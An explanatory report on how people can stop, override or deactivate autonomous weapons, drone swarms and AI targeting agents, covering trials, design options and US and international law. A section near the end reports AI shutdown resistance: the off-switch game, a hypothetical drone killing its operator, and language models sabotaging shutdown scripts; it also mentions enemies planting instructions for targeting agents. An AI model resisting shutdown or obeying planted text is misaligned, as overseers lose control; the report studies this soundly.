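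Safety depends on how much can change after approval. A vehicle moving at ten metres a second can travel at most 150 metres during a 15-second dive, so it stays within a circle of 0.07 square kilometres, and the software follows it continuously. If a brigade approves an attack on a tank formation and the drones take 20 minutes to arrive, a tank moving at the same speed could be anywhere within 12 kilometres of its original position, a circle of about 450 square kilometres. The delay is 80 times as long, but the area is 6,400 times as large because it grows with the square of the time.

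If the tanks have scattered and the link is down, the drones can search that circle for tanks, but they can't tell which ones the commander meant. A damaged, abandoned enemy tank, a friendly tank and a tank whose crew is surrendering may all match what the drones are searching for. Just Security warns that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original approval, and that it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack. The search widens the approval from "that formation" to "any tank around here", which the Pentagon's definition of a target group does not allow.

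Designers can prevent this by making approvals expire. For a single vehicle, approval might lapse if the camera loses sight of it for more than a second or two, so that the software never has to guess whether a vehicle coming out of the smoke is the approved one. For a formation, it might lapse after five minutes, or once the vehicles are more than a few hundred metres apart. The munition would then return to its ordinary lost-link response, such as going home. The enemy could exploit this by scattering and making smoke, but tank crews already do both when attacked.

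Even a target that stays still can become wrong to attack. A bridge that was clear when the operator approved the attack may have a bus on it five minutes later. While the link still works, the operator can state with each approval whether the attack may continue if the link is lost. The operator could allow this for a gun in an empty field but not for a bridge on a busy road. Making this choice takes a second or two, and a crew in a hurry may leave the manufacturer's setting unchanged, so the default should be to break off the attack.

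## Can one person stop a swarm, or software that has learned its behaviour?

An operator with one munition can take a second or two to decide whether an approved attack may continue without a link. With 100 munitions, there may not be time even to look at each target. Suppose each of 100 drones finds a possible target once every ten minutes, and an operator needs 20 seconds to judge a picture. A picture then arrives every six seconds on average, and judging them all would take more than three operators working without a pause. One operator could keep up with 30 drones at most, and only if no two pictures needed judging at once.

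A swarm is a group of vehicles that coordinate with one another and take orders as a group. The commander chooses tasks, and software assigns them to vehicles. This lets the commander manage many vehicles at once, but without seeing most of the decisions that might need stopping.

### How many vehicles can one person handle?

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is roughly how long the operator needs to deal with a robot that needs help.

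fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can work alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is 300 ÷ 30 + 1, or 11. The operator attends to one drone while the other ten operate on their own. Either halving the interaction time or doubling the neglect time raises fan-out to 21.

In practice, fan-out is lower. An operator who turns to a new drone must first work out where it is and what it was doing. If that adds ten seconds, fan-out falls from 11 to 8.5. If one instruction in five also goes wrong and the operator has to start again, the average interaction takes 50 seconds and fan-out falls to 7. Olsen and Goodrich expect interactions to get longer as robots are added, because the operator has more to search through and remember. Robots in a small space also get in each other's way.

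Waiting lowers the number further, because several drones can need help at once. If both times vary at random around their averages, then in a standard queueing model of the 11 drones, an average of nearly two are waiting at any moment, for about a minute each. A search robot or a weapon that needs approval only loses time while it waits, but a weapon that attacks unless someone vetoes it within 20 seconds will often have attacked before the operator gets to it.

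Fan-out is therefore a poor guide to how many weapons one person can supervise. It measures whether robots are making progress on their tasks, and as Olsen and Goodrich point out, a robot can move quickly towards its goal while heading into a dead end. A drone diving accurately at a bus would score well, because fan-out doesn't measure whether the target is the right one. The usual estimates of fan-out are too high even for productivity. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separated the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator believes it can. The larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots people managed, and the two most common models overestimated the number.

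### The OFFSET trials

The largest public tests of one person directing a swarm come from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its final trial took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. Two teams took part, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that their combined swarms had more than 300 small aircraft and ground vehicles.

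*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that a single human can. The Raytheon team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and chose ready-made tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building. Software then picked the vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own route. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play, and told Oregon State University that a single human cannot drive that many vehicles individually.

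The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. About 3 percent of the 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload, but during the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for visitors, 16 percent were. One weakness of the estimates is that the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the workload came from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Another is that there were only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system.

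The "100" included simulated vehicles. On the visitors' day, the team had 91 physical vehicles, and the commander reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones. The team's largest run had 140 physical vehicles, but two people commanded them. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that one operator on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 physical vehicles. That operator worked with a commander, an engineer who watched the vehicles' condition, a field officer and eight or nine support staff, so the whole operation had about 14 vehicles per person.

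Neither team used live weapons. Bluetooth beacons stood in for weapons and other payloads, and printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs. Each tag was easy to read and had only one meaning, but a real man carrying a pipe may look like he is carrying a rocket launcher. In one run of Northrop Grumman's swarm, 100 vehicles found 600 tags in about 20 minutes, about one every two seconds. No commander could have checked real people at that rate. Adams and colleagues expect less reliable recognition to increase the commander's workload. They had already found live video of little use because the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. Neither team measured whether a commander would notice a wrong attack and stop it.

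The closest thing to a test of stopping a swarm happened by accident. On November 17, in gusts of 28 miles an hour, the Raytheon team's commander launched a mission at 1:31 p.m. but received no data on where the vehicles were. Almost at once, drones of one model began falling out of the sky. Colleagues asked the commander to recall the rest of that model, but the commander could not give orders until the data returned and did not begin the recall until 1:37. The longest overload of the trial, four minutes and 15 seconds, had come earlier in the same shift, also during network trouble. On another occasion, the display ran at least half a minute behind events.

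Directing the swarm was manageable while the network and the software worked, and hardest when they failed. A commander is also most likely to need to stop something during such a failure, so the average workload is less reassuring than it looks.

### Swarms in 2025 and 2026

Swarms in combat have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from a local company, Swarmer, in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones coordinated with each other on when each would strike. One person can still watch every drone in a swarm of that size.

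Armies and manufacturers want larger groups of drones. The US Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles, according to Singsit (2026) in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system that lets one operator control drones working as a group, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. An Israeli manufacturer says it has shown one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone projects under an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

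The military case for large swarms is that cheap drones can overwhelm an expensive defence, and that no army has enough pilots to fly each one by hand. But a person who can launch many drones at once cannot necessarily stop them all.

### Ways to stop a swarm

The simplest way to stop a swarm is to broadcast one command to every vehicle. Northrop Grumman's operator had an emergency radio channel, separate from the main network, on which a single command made all the aircraft land and disarm. This was a sensible precaution, because if the program that assigned tasks had failed, the operator would otherwise have been unable to command the swarm. But the channel and the main network both used the 2.4 GHz range, so one jammer might have blocked them both. A vehicle behind a building or out of range would also not receive the command.

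Vehicles can also pass a stop command to one another. *Diffusion of Information in Robot Swarms* (2011) describes how messages can spread this way through a whole swarm, even though each robot has a short radio range and the network changes as the robots move. The command can then get around a building that blocks the operator's signal. If each relay works 95 percent of the time, a command that needs five relays arrives 77 percent of the time, and using two independent five-relay routes raises that to 95 percent. A robot may not know where a message started, so the robot must be able to authenticate the command.

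Relays don't help a group that has lost contact with the operator and the rest of the swarm. If its members can still communicate with one another and the software lets them divide tasks among themselves, they may keep attacking together after the operator has stopped the rest.

An operator may want to stop only part of a swarm, for example because the rest is defending a base. Northrop Grumman's operator could select a group by drawing a line around it on the map. A Raytheon team commander found selecting individual vehicles tedious and error-prone. The operator also has to know which vehicles are at fault, and if they all run the same faulty software, the ones left flying may go wrong in the same way.

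Stopping a vehicle may not cancel its task either. In the Raytheon team's system, a fresh drone could automatically replace one with a low battery. If an operator stops three drones that are attacking the wrong building, similar software might send three more. The stop command should therefore also cancel the task. Northrop Grumman's operator could cancel a task by scribbling over its symbol on the screen.

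The fourth method is to give permission that expires unless someone renews it. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot that went out of range just before its operator sent a stop command, and kept carrying out its last order. The researchers made the robots stand still by default and move only while a person held down a button. A swarm's permission to attack could likewise expire after 60 seconds. The operator would stop the swarm by not renewing the permission, and within a minute no vehicle could start an attack, even one that was out of contact.

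Each permission needs a fixed expiry time, or vehicles could keep an old one in force by passing it around. A person also has to renew it, because automatic renewal would show only that the control station is still switched on.

| Method | Vehicles out of the operator's contact | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast command | Carry on until contact returns or a built-in limit stops them | One jammer can block it |
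| Command passed between vehicles | Stop if any chain of vehicles reaches them | Does not reach a group that is cut off together |
| Stopping a subgroup | Carry on, and may no longer be where the display shows them | The operator has to pick the right vehicles |
| Permission that lapses | Stop when their last permission expires | Jamming halts the attack |

Suppose a swarm has 100 drones with one warhead each, and each drone attacks once every ten minutes on average. The operator can reach 85 of them directly, another ten through other drones, and five not at all. Broadcasting a stop command leaves 15 drones attacking, and they could make 15 wrong attacks before they run out of warheads. Relaying the command leaves five. If permission to attack also lapses after 60 seconds, those five will make one attack between them about half the time, and usually none if they lost contact some time ago.

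Lapsing permission is the only one of the four methods that works without a message getting through. It seems the best default for an attacking swarm over land, with a broadcast added so that the drones that receive it stop sooner. It is less suitable for a swarm defending a ship, because jamming would disarm the swarm.

Confirming that a swarm has stopped is harder than confirming that a single weapon has. If 97 of 100 drones report that they have stopped, the operator still has to find out what happened to the other three.

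### When software has learned its behaviour

Someone has to notice a problem before giving a stop command, and learned software makes problems harder to notice. Phalanx follows rules that engineers wrote. To make a program that recognises tanks, engineers show it many thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. They never write a rule for what a tank looks like, and they would find it very difficult to extract one from the finished program.

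When software has learned its behaviour, its failures are hard to foresee. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot that had learned to detect people. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree, and the robot detected none of the eight. A human guard would have noticed a moving box. Testers can check for the failures they think of, but nobody had anticipated that the robot would miss a person doing somersaults.

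Failures in learned software are also hard to recognise. If a crew sets Phalanx's speed limits badly, the gun's mistakes follow a pattern the crew can see. A learned program might correctly identify lorries viewed from the side for weeks, then mistake one viewed from above at dusk for a missile launcher. Automation bias makes such a mistake even harder to catch.

The program's confidence score also does not reliably warn of mistakes. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made images that look like noise or abstract patterns to people, but that a leading image-recognition program labelled as familiar objects with over 99 percent confidence. A weapon designed to refer decisions to a person only when its confidence is low would not do so in these cases.

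A software update can make an operator's experience out of date. Suppose the old version of a program gets 50 of 1,000 test pictures wrong and the new version gets 40 wrong, but the old version got 25 of those 40 right. The new version makes fewer mistakes, but most of them are new to its operators, who need to know which kinds of picture the program now classifies differently, as well as the new error rate.

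Limits that do not depend on the software recognising targets correctly therefore become more valuable. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and struck its own target in 2026, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. If a map confines attacks to an empty test range, a program can do little harm to anyone outside the range even if it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

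### Agents that plan attacks or pass on orders

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can also work as agents that carry out a series of steps and use other software. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and execute such steps for commanders. Just Security finds it unclear where such systems would fall in the Pentagon's definitions. It adds that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on parts of the kill chain before and after the weapons fired.

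Suppose an agent reads the night's reconnaissance reports, lists 40 targets, assigns drones to them and gives the plan to a commander, who approves it after two minutes. A human is in the loop, but spent an average of three seconds on each target. The agent's summary may read well even if it has merged two reports about different villages, and the commander would have to open the original reports to find out. An enemy might also plant text in a message it expects the agent to read, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction.

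Shutting down the agent would not recall orders it had already sent, so the drones would fly on towards their targets. The stop command has to reach the weapons as well, or every order has to expire, as the permissions in a swarm do. Requiring a person to issue a separate approval code for each target before the drones accept an order would also help, although someone in a hurry could still approve 40 in a row.

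In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed who may limit the use of such software. Anthropic had refused to drop a contract term that barred the use of its language model, Claude, in lethal autonomous weapons. A second term, on domestic mass surveillance, was also in dispute. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the Pentagon demanded use of the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

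The White House memorandum of June 2026 bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or materially changing a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, summarises the first rule as no "kill switches". The rule applies only to suppliers, and in Nguyen's reading the military must still be able to cut off a system that goes wrong.

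The rule makes military sense, because a company that can switch off software during a battle has power over the battle, and so does anyone who breaks into the company. But the supplier may also be the first to discover a dangerous fault, and it would need approval to disable the system, which could take time. Anthropic's contract term was a different kind of control, because it ruled out a use in advance instead of interrupting an attack. Nguyen thinks the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set such limits. Horowitz asks what the country gains by depriving itself of one of the leading AI companies.

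### Could software have reason to resist being stopped?

A program that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score could in principle favour actions that prevent a shut-down, because it scores nothing more once it is off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The robot in their model can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. It is meant to serve the person's interests but is uncertain what they are.

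Suppose the robot's program gives a proposed attack a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth minus 10. Attacking at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows which case it is, waiting for their decision is worth 6 on average, because they allow only the good attacks. The robot therefore does best by waiting and not disabling its off switch.

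The result holds only if the person decides well enough and the program is uncertain whether the attack is good. If the person decides wrongly 40 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 2 points, the same as attacking at once, and if the person errs more often, the program would score higher by not waiting. If the program is certain that the attack is good, it gains nothing by waiting. A confident but mistaken program therefore has the least to gain from human control, even though it most needs to be stopped.

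A better-known example of the problem is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In the story, the drone killed its operator for forbidding some attacks. After being trained not to do that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that it was a "thought experiment", and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. The story still illustrates the real design mistake of rewarding destroyed targets while giving no weight to obeying the operator.

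Tests of language models have since produced milder behaviour of this kind. In 2025 Palisade Research found that some models working on maths problems sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, in some runs even after they had been explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The tests did not involve weapons, and the recognition software in most current drones does not plan ahead. If designers put a planning agent in charge of a weapon, they should keep the stop mechanism where the agent cannot alter it, as in the munition whose separate safety controller arms the warhead.

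## What do law and policy require of override, deactivation and failsafes?

No treaty in force requires every autonomous weapon to have an override, a shut-down control or a failsafe. A few older treaties require failsafes in particular munitions, such as drifting mines under Hague Convention VIII. For other weapons, the closest thing to a legal duty to stop is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that governs wars between states.

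### The duty to cancel an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b) of the protocol, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not military, that it has special legal protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an operator sends a munition towards a building that intelligence reports describe as a command post. If the camera then shows patients at the windows, the operator has to call off the attack.

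Most states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. The ICRC considers the duty to be part of customary law, which binds those states too. In the ICRC's version, each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

Lawyers disagree about whether armies must therefore be able to stop a weapon after launch. An artillery shell cannot be recalled during its flight, which may last a minute, yet no government considers artillery unlawful for that reason. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it recorded its understanding that the duty applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. On this reading, a crew whose missile has no abort command cannot break the rule after launching it.

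Under this reading, however, a government could escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can stop. Other parts of Article 57 make that harder by requiring attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods. If an army has two equally effective munitions and can recall only one, it would need a good reason to use the other where civilians might appear.

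The justification needed for a weapon that nobody can recall depends largely on how long it flies. Suppose civilians enter a target area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that they arrive during a shell's one-minute flight is about one in 600. During a loitering munition's five-hour search, it is about 39 percent. Artillery is therefore a good precedent for a missile that nobody can recall during a one-minute flight, but a weak one for a weapon that searches for hours.

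The duty to cancel an attack also depends on when the attack begins. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. If the attack on a valley begins when a brigade launches its munition, the duty lasts for the whole search. If it begins only when the munition selects a vehicle and dives, the launch is preparation, and the attack may be over within 15 seconds. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a person makes the last decision at launch.

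The article also does not specify to whom a mistake must become apparent. A munition's camera may record a red cross on a roof without anyone seeing the picture. According to the Pentagon's law of war manual, the law binds people, not weapons, so the munition itself cannot breach a duty. But if its designers could feasibly have programmed it to break off the attack when it detects the emblem, leaving out that failsafe is a human decision that lawyers can judge.

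Article 57 therefore probably doesn't require every weapon to have an abort command. But leaving out a cheap and effective one would be hard to justify under the article, as would sending a weapon on a long search near civilians with no way to correct it.

### Weapons reviews

Under Article 36 of the same protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

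An Article 36 reviewer can ask what a weapon does when its link fails, how long an operator needs to stop it, and what happens if the stop command doesn't work. Without answers, it would be difficult to judge whether anyone can direct the weapon at a lawful target. But Article 36 does not require an override for approval. States review their own weapons and need not publish the results or show them to an outside body. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure.

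Software makes it harder to say when a weapon is new, because a program such as a drone's target recognition may change every week. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", and the size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect. Changing one setting, so that a munition attacks instead of holding fire when a countdown ends, moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. A retrained recognition program may differ in millions of parameters and still behave almost as before.

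### The American rules in detail

The 2023 directive is more specific than the law of war about stopping a weapon. Its four relevant rules each leave some decisions to designers or commanders.

| Rule | Which weapons | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End or ask | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must end it or get operator input before continuing | How wide the limits may be |
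| Deactivation | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | The interface must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | How quickly deactivation must work, and whether it must work after launch |
| "Governable" AI | Weapons that use AI | Engineers must build in the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" | Whether a person or the system itself does this |
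| Supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous weapons | Operators must be able to intervene and end engagements before damage becomes unacceptable | How much damage is unacceptable |

A munition can satisfy the first rule without a person intervening, by breaking off when its search time runs out, even if it has no radio contact. The deactivation rule needs a person, but a missile crew can arguably meet it with a control that disables the launcher and has no effect on missiles in the air. Only the fourth rule requires that an operator be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. That rule is part of a definition, so a weapon that fails it is classed as an unsupervised autonomous weapon, not banned. It loses the exemptions for supervised defences and normally has to pass senior review.

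In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the two rounds of approval and the checks that go with them. The waiver doesn't cover the general policy on design, so a weapon fielded under one should still have an interface with clear deactivation procedures. But the officials who would normally verify this before fielding might not do so. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver can last.

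LawAI, a research institute, lists an autonomous-weapons waiver policy among the notable provisions of the US defence act for fiscal 2026. A provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice would have to describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long the waiver is expected to last, though part of the notice could be classified.

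The directive does not require a human in the loop, and neither did its earlier version, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out. The confusion persisted in June 2026, when a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", although the published text contains no such statement.

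### A new directive is overdue

President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum ordering an update, on June 5, 2026, so the 90-day deadline was September 3. No new version was public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it, so outsiders can only go by the 2023 version.

Under the memorandum, the new directive must be consistent with a policy that all AI in national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A directive that let weapons run without any possibility of correction would be hard to reconcile with this definition. But the definition does not require a person to take the action, or require it to happen during an engagement. An army that studied a mistaken attack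 the next morning and reprogrammed its drones would arguably be taking corrective action.

Critics worry more about speed than about definitions. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz is less concerned and told NOTUS that the military will want weapons it can rely on. The Republican senator Mike Rounds expects any policy on this technology to be outdated within six months, which supports the yearly reviews that the memorandum also orders.

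If the rules are revised often, however, a munition may reach the field after the rules it was designed under have changed, and it is much cheaper to put a separate command receiver into a new design than into 10,000 finished drones. Frequent revision also lets the people who are supposed to follow the limits loosen them every year.

### What the Senate proposed

A law would be harder to change than a policy. The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on June 10. The framework, which the Republican majority accepted, largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

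*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and include ways for people to intervene or terminate the use of force. The weapons would also need failsafes that enable manual control, enough monitoring data for their controllers, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The framework would write the existing senior review into law and ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

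The detailed wording makes these duties weaker than a summary suggests. Similar language in S. 4682, a bill before the U.S. Congress, applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the bill requires supervision and intervention only "when appropriate given system design". A designer could therefore argue that a missile with no data link needs no abort function because its design does not allow for one. Without the design qualification, the bill would outlaw ordinary fire-and-forget missiles. A narrower exception, for example for flights of less than a minute or two, would have protected those missiles while keeping the requirement for munitions that search for hours.

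The failsafe clause in S. 4682 calls for mechanisms "to enable manual control" when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed or spoofed. The crew of a ship's gun can take manual control because they are next to it. But the operator of a distant drone cannot do so if an enemy has jammed the only radio link. The drone would need a second link or an optical fibre, or else a failsafe that works without a person, such as breaking off the attack.

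According to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), a summary of the Coons-Reed bill, weapons need a manual override only until AI systems are about as reliable as crewed ones. Reliability seems to be the wrong measure, because a machine that fails less often than people can still do more damage if each failure leads to many wrong attacks. An override is useful because it cuts off such a series. A better test would compare the expected number of wrong attacks with and without the override, and also count the correct attacks that operators would wrongly cancel.

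Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's text would essentially ban the use of AI or autonomous technology for lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve. In its less detailed version, the House committee told the Pentagon to update its directive while considering many of the same issues, but left the answers to the department.

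By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released a final text on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The procurement and research titles of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) include sections on autonomous counter-drone defences and uncrewed ships, but no section heading there matches the Senate's framework. The framework may still be in a later title, where Congress often puts AI rules. It remains a proposal until both chambers pass a bill that contains it and the president signs that bill.

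### What other governments accept

Many governments accept the principle of a stop function as long as the commitment isn't binding. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for safeguards against failures, including the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". NATO's 2021 principles for military AI have a very similar passage under "governability". Both resemble the Pentagon's 2020 principle, and neither specifies how quickly a stop has to work.

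Britain rejects a single standard of human control for all weapons. It has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but that involvement need not take place during the attack. British policy gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where real-time supervision could make the defences fire too late. People instead exercise control earlier, through the weapon's design and the limits they set. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's internal rulebook on dependable AI, published in November 2024, turns Britain's ethical principles into duties for project teams and requires senior officers to answer for them. The approach suits ship defence well, but "context-appropriate" is too vague for an outsider to tell whether a particular drone complies.

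Russia argues that existing law is sufficient, opposes new binding rules, and rejects "meaningful human control" as a legal standard. It wants each state to decide how it keeps control. Its disagreement with other governments is not mainly about engineering, since in its own papers at the UN talks Russia has named prompt intervention, deactivation and limits on targets, time and area as possible means of control. But Russia's use of a drone with no antenna in Zaporizhzhia is difficult to reconcile with prompt intervention, because it leaves the limits set by users before launch as the only means of control.

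China's position is less strict in effect than its wording suggests. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention throughout a mission, nobody can terminate them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper described acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time.

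If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, hardly any real weapon qualifies. A munition with a two-hour timer and a list of permitted targets would fall outside the definition even if no one could recall it, because it does not kill regardless of its target. If it were enough that no one could terminate the weapon, the definition would cover many missiles that China and other countries already own. Many weapons also fall between China's two categories, including fire-and-forget missiles, which people control until launch but cannot suspend afterwards.

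### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and later assigned the subject to a group of governmental experts. In 2023 they told the group to work out the elements of an instrument by the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in 2026, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

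The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a draft that negotiators call the rolling text because it changes after each session. The 2024 and 2025 versions cover weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A drone that waits for approval therefore falls outside the draft, even if its operator approves everything. The draft would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapons it covers.

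Much of the draft concerns limits that users would set in advance on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of the operation. It names self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation as mechanisms that can help enforce these limits. The draft also treats people's ability to intervene or deactivate a weapon after activation as part of control, but how much of this ability a weapon needs depends on the context. The draft contains no figures. Amended Protocol II limits how many scattered anti-personnel mines may still work after 120 days, but the draft has no equivalent for drones that leave their permitted area.

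This ordering is reasonable, given how often operators have failed to use a stop control in time. But it leaves a gap, because a user can comply by setting limits that are far too wide, such as an area of 10,000 square kilometres or a duration of a month.

Delegations disagreed about the word "control". The United States preferred "judgement", which a commander can exercise before launch, while many treaty supporters wanted control that continues into the attack. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. Others disagreed, and because the CCW works by consensus, a single government can block a decision.

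*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the Review Conference ended on November 21, 2026 with an agreement to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. If the text becomes a protocol, it will bind only the states that join it.

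### The case for binding rules

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of operation, and the situations in which armies use them. It would also require that people be able to supervise these weapons, and to intervene and deactivate them in time.

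It mainly argues that the law of war requires a person to judge particular facts, such as whether this building is a military objective now. Someone who launches a weapon without knowing what it will attack, or when, cannot make that judgment properly. The limits on area and time keep the circumstances of the attack closer to those the person knew about at launch, and supervision lets a person take account of what has changed since.

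Campaigners add that voluntary rules are too easy to change. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the legal, ethical and security risks. Events in 2026 have strengthened the campaigners' argument. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, as Liang recounts, and five months later the president ordered a rewrite of the directive. Campaigners also point out that the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions influenced some states that never joined.

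### The case against

Opponents of a treaty requiring real-time intervention reply that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. They argue that such a treaty would either ban useful weapons that operators cannot recall or contain so many exceptions that it would add little. It might also prevent armies from using weapons that hit their targets more reliably than the ones they replace. Governments that expect heavy jamming fear that they would obey a ban while their enemies ignored it.

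The history of the mine ban gives some support to the last fear. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided to leave that treaty because they wanted mines to defend their borders. States may also leave a treaty on autonomous weapons as soon as they feel threatened, which is when the treaty would matter.

The argument from existing law is less convincing. It is unclear whether the duty to cancel an attack requires a weapon to have an abort at all, and states interpret the duty differently. A treaty could settle the question without banning ordinary missiles. For example, it could require a working abort on any weapon that searches for longer than a few minutes where civilians may be present, and automatic expiry where no communications link can work. The drawback for armies is that a weapon that can be aborted remotely needs a receiver,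 which gives the enemy one more thing to attack. But the rule would have little effect on Phalanx, most air-to-air missiles or CAPTOR's successors in deep water.

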